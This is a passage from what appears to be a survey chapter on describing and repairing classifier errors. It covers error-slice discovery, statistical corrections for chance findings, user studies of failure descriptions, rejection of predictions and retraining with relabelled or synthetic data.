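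*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) avoids such repetition with the minimum description length principle. In its general form, a rule is worth keeping if it shortens a complete record of the data by more bits than the rule itself takes to write down. Over the 1,000 predictions, A would save about 87 bits and B about 7. Singling out one rule from a list of 1,000 candidates takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so A would be worth keeping and B would not. Lakkaraju's penalty for long rules has a similar purpose, but it does not depend on how well a rule predicts errors.

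### The need for correct predictions

A table appears in 36 of the 60 errors, but also in 364 photographs that the classifier got right. A sink under the label "conference room" appears in 30 errors and 20 correct predictions, so it is the better clue even though it covers fewer errors. Because the errors alone don't show this, Hedderich and colleagues search for word patterns that distinguish a text classifier's errors from its correct predictions.

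Other methods instead compare a group with inputs outside it. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) clusters texts and keeps the clusters in which a classifier errs more often than usual. One language model describes a cluster, and another checks which texts fit the description. The first then rewrites the description, up to five times, until it fits more than 80% of the texts in the cluster and fewer than 20% of those outside. This makes the description specific to the cluster but not to the errors, because the cluster also contains texts that the classifier got right.

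The improvement in wording can be slight. The first description of one cluster of news articles was that science and technology articles "discuss legal and regulatory challenges" in the internet and technology sectors. The refined version was that such issues "are debated in various news articles". Menon and Srivastava consider "debated" more precise, but a reader would probably sort articles the same way with either description.

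In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) look for counterexamples to a group's description, either inputs outside the group that resemble the description or inputs inside it that do not. For a group of night-time photographs of empty highways, the first description did not mention that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. Adding a busy city street as a counterexample produced the phrase "clear and uncongested highway". In another case, images from outside the group changed "fruit" to "apple". But on average, adding outside examples raised the similarity between the descriptions and the correct ones only from 65 to 67 on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of about 3.

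Stringham and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe a model's failures, giving it either the wrong answers alone or the wrong and right answers side by side. A second language model then rated how closely the descriptions matched the known patterns. The wrong answers alone led to better matches in six of seven tests, which seems to count against using contrast at all. But the rating used only the best match for each known pattern, so a list could also include any number of false descriptions, such as "shows a table", without losing points.

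### Chance findings

A search that tries thousands of descriptions will find some that look good by luck. Suppose it tries 5,000, none of which has any real connection with the errors, and keeps those that pass a statistical test at the 5% level. About 250 will pass. Even a short list is risky. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding among m descriptions is

1 − (1 − α)^m

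where α is the level of the test, as *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) explains. At 5%, that is 64% for 20 descriptions and over 99% for 100.

Description B covers 400 photographs and contains 36 errors, while a random group of that size would contain 24 on average. The probability of getting at least 36 by chance is about one in 1,000, which would be convincing if B were the only description tried. But among 5,000 descriptions of the same size that were unrelated to the errors, about five would contain at least 36 errors by chance. Even with that many descriptions tried, chance would not plausibly explain description A, which contains 30 errors in 50 photographs, where a random group would contain three on average.

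Testing the survivors on new data removes most of the false findings. About 12 of the 250 would pass a second test at 5%. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) makes the same calculation for a single hypothesis, which has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 chance of passing both tests by luck, and warns that retesting lowers the risk but does not solve the problem.

Researchers can deal with the remaining dozen by making the second test stricter. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 250 survivors, each would have to pass at 0.05/250 = 0.0002. Without the first round, each of the 5,000 descriptions would have to pass at 0.00001. However, a second round leaves less data for each test, which makes each test more likely to miss a real failure. The 2016 paper notes that researchers generally consider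 splitting the data inferior to a corrected test on all of it.

Siegl and colleagues split their data in half, search for groups in one half and test them on the other. They compare each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance, then apply a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. This correction is less strict than Bonferroni, which limits the chance of reporting any false finding. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* compares such corrections with α-investing, in which each test uses up part of a budget for false findings and each discovery adds to it. Testing the most promising groups first made α-investing slightly more accurate than the alternatives.

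Minimum description length is another safeguard. Singling out one rule takes more bits when there are more candidates, so a rule chosen from a longer list has to save more bits in describing the data. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) interprets the length of its rules, in bits, as a correction for multiple testing.

Researchers can also test fewer descriptions. *Context-Aware Testing* proposes having a language model suggest likely failures first, then testing only those. With 20 suggestions, about one would pass by luck at the 5% level, instead of 250. But suggestions based on general knowledge are likely to be ones an expert would have expected anyway, so this approach may find fewer surprising failures.

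Not every long list of error slices is due to chance. *FailureAtlas* searched for failures in an image generator and counted 56% of the 439,467 combinations it tried as error slices. Even if 5% of all the combinations had qualified by chance, they would make up less than a tenth of the list. But when more than half of the combinations qualify, learning that a given one is on the list tells a reader little.

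### Separating images is not predicting errors

Some scores of informativeness do not involve a classifier. Eschner, Kramml and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis*, gave 20 people 100 computer-generated pictures of workers in different occupations and asked them to write down concepts that described the pictures' similarities and differences. Crowd workers then judged which concepts applied to which pictures. The researchers defined informativeness as the share of pictures with a unique combination of concepts. It ranged from 0.88 to 1.0 and averaged 0.98.

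Seven yes-or-no concepts allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, enough in principle to tell 100 pictures apart. The participants' maps had a median of 28 entries. With that many, even labels assigned by coin toss would give nearly every picture a unique combination, so a high score is weak evidence that the concepts are good. Being able to single out any picture is still useful for searching a collection, which is the use Eschner and colleagues have in mind.

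A vocabulary that makes every picture unique can be a disadvantage for describing failures. The inputs in a failure region have something in common, but such a vocabulary makes it easy to write a separate description for every error. Other people may also not think in the same concepts. In the study, about 60% of the concepts came from only one participant, and 11 did not apply to any of the pictures.

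### What people learn from descriptions

Menon and Srivastava tested whether people grasp a pattern better from a description than from examples. They showed 24 online workers either a description of an error-prone cluster of texts or some texts from it, then asked them to judge whether new texts belonged to the cluster. The new texts from outside the cluster were deliberately similar to a text inside it.

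| | Examples | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Time taken | 185 seconds | 177 seconds |
| Helpfulness rating | 3.00 | 3.83 |

The paper reports statistical significance only for the helpfulness rating, and calls it marginal. The workers also never had to predict an error. They showed that they could apply a description, which is necessary for foreseeing failures but not sufficient, because the classifier may have been right about many of the texts they correctly placed in the cluster.

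In the study by Johnson and colleagues, students wrote the descriptions themselves, and their impressions were a poor guide to whether the descriptions were correct. They found the sets of images from both slice discovery methods easier to describe than random errors. On average, they thought about 13 of the 20 images in a set fitted their description, compared with about nine for random errors. The two methods did equally well on this, even though Domino's sets led to correct descriptions more often than PlaneSpot's. The researchers could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions, because they required at least 15 matching photographs for each, so the success rates may not hold for descriptions of rare things. They suggest showing users photographs that contradict their descriptions, not only the ones that fit best.

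A description can be correct and easy to apply but add nothing to what people already know. To account for this when choosing what to teach, Mozannar and colleagues look for regions where people rely on a model when they should not, or ignore it when they should rely on it, and measure the gain from correcting this habit. Suppose that people working alone would label 40 of A's 50 photographs correctly, while the classifier labels 20 correctly. Using the description to teach people to ignore the classifier on these photographs would add 20 correct answers if they had been accepting its labels, but none if they already ignored it.

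In the study's main experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads with a model's help, with 50 people in each condition. Those who had no lessons were right 77.2% of the time. Those who first took lessons about regions, each with a description and advice on whether to rely on the model, were right 82.6% of the time. A third group took lessons based on Domino's regions, without descriptions, and was right 80.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. Because this group's lessons used different regions and also lacked descriptions, the study does not show how much the descriptions contributed.

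The lessons had no effect in a second experiment, in which people answered MMLU questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. Accuracy was 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure. People working alone had answered only 52.8% of the questions correctly, so someone who realised the model was probably wrong might still not have had a better answer.

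They therefore reused the questions and descriptions, but asked people only whether they would use the model for each question. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, judged the same 20 questions before and after the lessons. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. The descriptions apparently helped people foresee the model's failures without making people more accurate at the task.

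There was no group that took the test twice without lessons, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions again. The results also varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Correct judgements before | Correct judgements after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Where people got worse at predicting errors, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not clearly fit. A correct description can therefore make its reader's predictions worse if it is vague about which questions it covers.

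People often describe a model's failures inaccurately, even when the failures are clear-cut. Mozannar and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants had to describe the regions where a simulated model went wrong. Only half did so accurately, and those who did performed significantly better with the model's help than the others did.

### Planted and natural errors as tests

The researchers in that earlier study could mark descriptions as right or wrong because they had decided in advance where the model would fail. Plumb and colleagues built a test, SpotCheck, on the same principle. It generates pictures of simple shapes that vary in colour, size and texture, and trains a classifier to tell whether a picture contains a square. To create a blind spot, SpotCheck mislabels one kind of picture during training, such as pictures with both a square and a circle. The classifiers were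 about 99% accurate outside their blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

Such a test has the advantage of a complete list of failures, so any other group a method reports is a false alarm. With an ordinary model, that group could be a real failure that nobody had planted. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained models to fail on known slices, but these models could also be failing elsewhere, so the team added tests with simulated predictions in which all the other errors were random.

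Planted errors are unrealistic in other ways. In SpotCheck, the error rate jumps from almost nothing to nearly 100% at the edge of a blind spot, whereas Johnson and colleagues accepted a drop of 20 points. A planted error also has a name before the search begins, which favours any method whose vocabulary contains that name. In the Scalpel-HS experiment, for example, the planted concepts came from the same scene graphs that the method uses to group photographs. Leaving the planted word out of the vocabulary would make the test harder and more realistic. A good method should then return something close to that word or report that nothing fits.

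Tests with planted errors and tests with natural errors can also rank methods differently. Plumb and colleagues found that PlaneSpot, which they developed, often beat the existing methods they tested, which included Domino. When Johnson and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, tried both methods on natural errors, Domino did better. Its advantage was not statistically significant at most thresholds, and the studies also used different measures, since the first scored groups of images and the second scored what people wrote about them. Still, success with planted errors is not enough to show that a method will help people describe natural ones.

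Natural errors have no known list of correct descriptions to check a method against. Johnson and colleagues measured the error rate on new inputs, which shows whether a description is true but not how many other true descriptions the method missed.

Stringham and colleagues compromised by using labels that came with the data, such as the subject of an exam question. They could then calculate the error ratio for every subject and treat the worst subjects as known failures, without planting any. These failures are real, but the list is incomplete. If a model also failed on questions with a double negative, a method that discovered this failure would get no credit, because no subject label corresponds to it.

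## When a description helps to detect or repair errors

A description can be correct and informative without reducing a classifier's errors. It is effective if people who use it catch or repair more errors than they would without it. People usually write a description after looking at some errors, and they could instead use those errors directly, for instance by adding them to the training data with the right labels or searching for similar inputs. A fair test therefore compares two groups that start with the same errors and spend the same amount of effort, only one of which uses a description.

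Suppose two engineers each have 50 misclassified photographs and ten hours to find more. One spends all ten hours checking photographs that look like the 50 and finds 200 new errors. The other spends two hours writing a description and eight hours checking photographs that fit it, and finds 240. The gain from using a description is 40 more errors found. The gain would look much larger if the second engineer were compared with one who checked photographs at random, but most of it would come from having the 50 errors to start with.

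### Withholding predictions

A description is most directly useful for rejection, in which a system withholds some predictions and passes those inputs to a person. A system that rejects only low-confidence predictions misses every unknown unknown, but it could also reject inputs that match the description of a known failure.

Whether this pays depends on the cost of a mistake. Let a right prediction be worth 1, a wrong one −k and a withheld one 0. If the classifier's error rate on a group of inputs is e, accepting its predictions is worth on average

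(1 − e) − k · e

per input. This is negative when e is above 1/(1 + k), so with k = 4 the system should withhold any group with an error rate above 20%. In the earlier example of the room classifier, 30 of the 50 photographs labelled "conference room" despite a visible sink were errors. Accepting them is worth 20 − 4 × 30 = −100, so withholding them gains 100. The 400 photographs with a table contained 36 errors. Accepting those is worth 364 − 4 × 36 = 220, so withholding them would lose 220, although it would stop more errors.

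In *The Science of Rejection*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2021) also subtract 1 for each withheld prediction, because someone else then has to do the work. For a well-calibrated classifier, this lowers the confidence at which a prediction is worth accepting from k/(k + 1) to (k − 1)/(k + 1), or from 0.8 to 0.6 when k = 4. They point out that a badly calibrated model would still be useful if people knew which inputs to trust it on. They prefer describing failures in terms of concepts to listing examples, because developers and users could then understand when the model fails. That is a good reason to write descriptions for people, but a system might reject errors just as well after learning from the examples alone.

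### A rejector built from required concepts

Chen (2022), in *Towards a Safer and More Reliable Selective Classifier*, tried rejection on the room photographs and biased networks from the Scalpel-HS experiments. For each kind of room, Chen listed the objects that workers in the SHOULD-KNOW task had rated as relevant, added objects that a detector found to be characteristic of that room, and checked the list by hand. A program then matched the highlighted areas of saliency maps with the detected objects to infer which listed objects the network had used. A decision tree was trained on these objects to predict whether the network was right, and the system withheld the predictions that the tree classified as wrong.

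Chen sampled 225 right and 225 wrong predictions for each of two networks and set aside a fifth for testing. In the eight cases that the thesis presents as representative, 14–46% of the predictions the rejector withheld were right, and many of the errors it withheld had confidence above 0.8, so it could catch unknown unknowns. But half of the sampled predictions were errors, and where errors are rarer, the rejector would withhold more right predictions for each error it stopped.

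Chen also compared the rejector with a confidence threshold tuned on 300 other photographs. The threshold alone gave the most value in five of the eight cases, and combining it with the rejector gave the most value in the other three.

However, the set-up left the rejector few confident errors to catch. Chen had turned the task into separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photograph shows a bedroom. A kitchen that the network had labelled "kindergarten" then counted as a correct "no" to that question, which may have removed many of the planted errors. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from almost 0.4 to mostly below 0.1. Chen expects the rejector to do better with poorly calibrated classifiers, but across 13 cases the correlation between poor calibration and the rejector's value was only 0.33–0.52, depending on the measure of value.

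It is also unclear whether the human requirements helped. The kitchen list included "kid", and the bedroom list included "cats" and "banner", which a model hardly needs to recognise either room. The thesis shows two kitchens that the network labelled "dining room" with confidence 0.79 and 0.83, apparently because of chairs and tables. Chen says the rejector caught these errors because chairs and tables are not features of a kitchen, but the kitchen list includes tables. The tree may simply have learned which highlighted objects tend to accompany errors. A second tree trained on all detected objects, without the lists, would have shown whether the requirements added anything.

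### Searching for more errors

A description can also guide a search for undiscovered errors. In a workflow that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, as summarised by Han and colleagues, people look for patterns in confident errors, and the researchers use those patterns to train a second classifier that picks out further errors. Finding patterns is worth the effort only if it leads to more new errors than training directly on the known errors, which is what Attenberg and colleagues did. Han and colleagues add that people may find it hard to define patterns in complex photographs. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues did not test whether the wording of their triples helped to find errors. Vandenhof and Law came closer to a fair test by comparing workers with and without their rules, and found that the rules helped on two of three datasets.

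*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) measured how many errors a description leads to. Users of its tool, AdaVision, type a phrase such as "stop sign", and the tool uses CLIP to retrieve matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks which pictures the tested model got wrong. The next search combines the phrase with up to three of the marked pictures, preferably failures, so the results move towards pictures the model is more likely to get wrong. The user can then reword the phrase to fit those pictures. For example, users found that a commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

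The researchers took the five phrases that had led to the most failures for each of six kinds of object, including bananas and brooms. They retrieved new pictures for each phrase and counted how often two classifiers named an object not in the picture.

| Source of the phrase | Failures, ViT-H/14 | Failures, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two versions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 25.5% and 20.4% |
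| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

With AdaVision's phrases, someone checking 100 pictures for the first classifier would find about 28 errors instead of one. The comparison with Domino is less fair, because a person spent about 20 minutes on each kind of object with AdaVision, while Domino wrote its captions automatically from errors in an existing test set. Users developed the phrases by testing only ViT-H/14, so the high failure rate on ResNet-50 suggests that many phrases described pictures that are hard for classifiers in general.

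Gao and colleagues also tested what examples add to a phrase. With broad phrases such as "a photo of a lemon", searches that also used earlier failures found more errors in 100 results than searches by phrase alone. In a study with 40 people, participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as they did searching by phrase alone, although the tool also suggested new phrases and sorted the results. Neither test measured the value of the description, because that would require keeping the examples and removing the phrase.

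### Repair by relabelling

The simplest repair is to label the errors correctly and retrain the classifier. Han and colleagues did this in rounds, starting with a classifier trained only on photographs of birds, zebras and trains. The test photographs also showed aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks.

To choose photographs for relabelling, the researchers ranked the other test photographs by similarity to each confidently classified one, first by the network's features and then by the words in people's captions. If the two rankings differed a lot, the classifier had probably misinterpreted the photograph. In each round, they used the captions to relabel the 100 photographs whose rankings differed most. One version of the method added only photographs of the three missing classes to the training data.

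After nine rounds, this version's error rate on the missing classes fell from 100% (529 photographs) to 18% (95 of 520). The classifier also became less confident in its remaining errors. At first, its average confidence in wrong answers for these classes was 0.785, compared with 0.678 for its other errors, but by the second round the difference was no longer significant. Retraining therefore turned some unknown unknowns into known unknowns, which a confidence threshold can catch.

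Nobody wrote a description of a failure in this experiment, and one would probably have added little, because the correct label already identifies the problem when a class is missing from the training data. About 100 photographs per missing class were enough for most of the improvement. A description is more useful when the label does not reveal the pattern. For example, relabelling a white dog as "dog" does not show that its colour caused the mistake.

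### Training examples written from hypotheses

Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, used descriptions to repair text classifiers. Starting from a confident error, either a person or a language model carries out three tasks:

1. **Abstraction:** propose a reason for the error that would also explain similar errors.
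2. **Extrapolation:** propose a different weakness, related to the same text, that nobody has observed yet.
3. **Generation:** write a new text that fits one of these hypotheses, and label it.

In the paper's illustration, a classifier labels a sad text "positive" with 0.94 confidence after "dejected" replaces "sad". The first hypothesis is that uncommon words confuse the classifier, and the second is that "despairing" would too. The researchers add new texts that use these words to the training data.

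Lippmann and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a film review is positive, and whether a sentence answers a question. They repaired two classifiers, the small language model BERT and the larger Llama 2 7B. Either 168 online workers or GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the hypotheses and new texts, and the new texts enlarged each training set by 2%. For comparison, the researchers added the same number of relabelled errors instead. To obtain more errors, they used software to change the wording or spelling of texts but not the meaning, and they counted confident errors on test texts altered in the same way.

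| Task | Fewer confident errors, relabelling | Fewer confident errors, language model's hypotheses | Fewer confident errors, people's hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 6.2% | 27.7% | 43.7% |
| Film reviews | 8.1% | 23.8% | 18.7% |
| Question and answer | 9.6% | 18.8% | 2.6% |
| Average | 8.0% | 23.4% | 21.7% |

The table averages results across both classifiers and two kinds of alteration. The paper's introduction gives averages of 22.4% for the language model and 15.8% for people, but its detailed results support the figures above. The language model's hypotheses beat relabelling in all 12 comparisons, and people's hypotheses beat it in nine. The three exceptions all involved questions and answers.

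People's results varied widely. In the best case, BERT's confident errors on sentence meaning fell from 952 to 418. With the other kind of alteration, they fell only from 936 to 802. In the worst case, on questions and answers, they rose from 1,923 to 2,028. Several participants had not fully understood that task, so some of the training examples they wrote were probably poor.

### Fewer confident errors, but not many more right answers

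A classifier can make fewer confident errors by giving more right answers or by becoming less confident in its wrong ones. The paper's appendix helps to separate the two, because it also gives the accuracy on altered texts. These are the figures for BERT in the best case:

| Training data added | Confident errors | Accuracy on altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 9.8% |
| Relabelled errors | 911 | 10.4% |
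| Language model's texts | 851 | 17.4% |
| People's texts | 418 | 13.0% |

With people's texts, BERT made 534 fewer confident errors, but its accuracy rose by only 3.2 points, or about 55 more right answers on the 1,725 test texts. Most of the other confident errors must have remained errors, but with lower confidence. With the language model's texts, BERT made only 101 fewer confident errors but gave about 131 more right answers, so these texts were better for correcting mistakes.

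Lowering confidence in wrong answers is still useful in a system that rejects uncertain predictions. But if retraining also lowered the classifier's confidence in its right answers, the system would reject more of those too. The paper does not report whether this happened.

The alterations also limit how far the result applies to ordinary use. BERT's 82.4% accuracy on unaltered texts implies about 300 errors there, confident or not, so at least two thirds of the 952 confident errors came from the alterations. Most of the retrained classifiers stayed within about one point of their original accuracy on unaltered texts.

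### What the hypotheses contributed

The comparison with relabelling changes both whether the texts are new and whether they are based on hypotheses. One classifier learns from existing texts with corrected labels, and the other learns from new texts written from hypotheses. The new texts might help simply because they are more varied. The language model that wrote them was given the original and altered texts along with the hypothesis, so it could have imitated those texts without using the hypothesis. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a control in which the same model writes equally many texts from the errors, without a stated hypothesis.

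Nobody checked whether the hypotheses were true either. When "thoughtless" replaced "haphazard" in a film review, the language model's second hypothesis was about the word "hypocrite", which did not appear in the passage.

A preliminary experiment in the appendix comes closer to testing correct descriptions. Lippmann and colleagues created blind spots in a simpler classifier by removing film reviews that contained certain positive or negative words. They then wrote accurate hypotheses themselves and had a language model write reviews to match them.

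| Training data before repair | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 1,725 | 784 | 55% |
| A random tenth of the reviews | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31% |
| Reviews without certain positive words | 4,607 | 1,201 | 74% |
| Reviews without certain negative words | 4,394 | 845 | 81% |
| Reviews without some words of both kinds | 9,231 | 2,331 | 75% |

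The first classifier had no planted gap, but its confident errors still fell by more than half. Much of the improvement therefore does not require a description of a particular gap. The random tenth is a better comparison for the three classifiers with planted gaps, because their training sets were about as small. Their confident errors fell by 74–81%, compared with 31% for the random tenth, which is the paper's best sign that a correct description helps. Even so, their accuracy on ordinary reviews changed by less than a percentage point, and the share of alterations that fooled them changed by less than two. As with BERT, most of the change seems to have been in confidence.

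The relabelling baseline had as many training texts as the other methods but less money. Using people cost $1,072 and using the language model cost $46, while relabelling required no new texts. At the workers' wage of $12 an hour, $1,072 would pay for about 89 hours of labelling, so people's hypotheses might compare less well with relabelling on an equal budget.

### Repairing an image classifier

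Gao and colleagues retrained ViT-H/14 on 600 pictures that AdaVision had found, 20 for each of 30 phrases. To control for the effect of new training data, they compared this with retraining on 600 pictures retrieved with generic phrases such as "an image of a lemon".

| Test pictures | Accuracy before | After 600 generic pictures | After 600 AdaVision pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures for the 30 phrases | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
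| The same phrases, pictures from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| The same six classes in five unfamiliar datasets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet, the original dataset | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

Accuracy on new pictures for the phrases rose by 18.6 points, but generic pictures alone accounted for 9.9 of those points. The AdaVision pictures added the other 8.7. They also added 7.7 points on pictures from Google, so the classifier had not merely adapted to one collection. On the five unfamiliar datasets, generic pictures accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

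This is better evidence than the text experiments provide, because accuracy measures right answers and the control had the same number of new pictures. But the AdaVision pictures differed from the generic ones in two ways, since they matched a description and came from a search for failures. A third classifier, retrained on 600 failures chosen without phrases, would have shown how much the descriptions contributed. The researchers also did not separate confident errors from others, so the improvement may be smaller for unknown unknowns.

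### Side effects

Repairing errors in one region can cause errors in another. As Han and colleagues' classifier learned the missing classes, its errors on birds, zebras and trains rose from 29 to 59, or from 5.7% to 11.2%. Some of this increase was hard to avoid, since a classifier that has not learned the aeroplane class cannot mistake a bird for an aeroplane. The repair was clearly worthwhile overall, because the total error rate fell from 54% to 15%, but it might not have been for someone who mainly needed to identify birds.

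Training a model to fix one error can cause others that overall accuracy may not reveal. ViT-H/14 had often labelled lemons next to tea "consommé", and training it on more pictures of lemons beside cups could teach it to call real consommé "lemon". Gao and colleagues therefore tested 19 control topics where they most expected such damage, including pictures of consommé. Accuracy on them rose from 91.3% to 91.9% after the training. The descriptions helped the researchers decide where to look for side effects, which a list of errors might not have done. They warn that smaller models may lose more of what they have already learned.

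### True descriptions and wrong remedies

Even a true description may lead engineers to the wrong repair. ViT-H/14 tended to label pictures of kitchen counters "microwave", including pictures of a banana on a counter. "Bananas on kitchen counters" is a correct description, but engineers who relied on it would collect more pictures of bananas on counters. The classifier might then learn an exception for bananas and keep labelling a counter with a loaf of bread "microwave". If the description named the counter as the cause, engineers would collect pictures of many different things on counters. Gao and colleagues checked that the classifier still recognised microwaves, but not whether it still applied the label to counters without one.

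A vague description can waste an engineer's effort. One of Domino's captions was "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it, so an engineer who collected 100 of them would get about 90 that the classifier already handled correctly.

The right remedy also depends on why the region exists. If the classifier fails on white dogs because it has seen too few, more photographs of white dogs should help. If annotators mislabelled the white dogs in the training data, new photographs labelled by the same annotators would reinforce the mistake. The description "white dogs" fits both cases, so someone would have to inspect the training data to find out which applies.

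A successful repair can make the description out of date. Suppose 50 photographs are labelled "conference room" despite a visible sink, and retraining reduces the errors among them from 30 to five. With k = 4, accepting the predictions is now worth 45 − 4 × 5 = 25, and a system that still withheld them because of the old description would lose that value.
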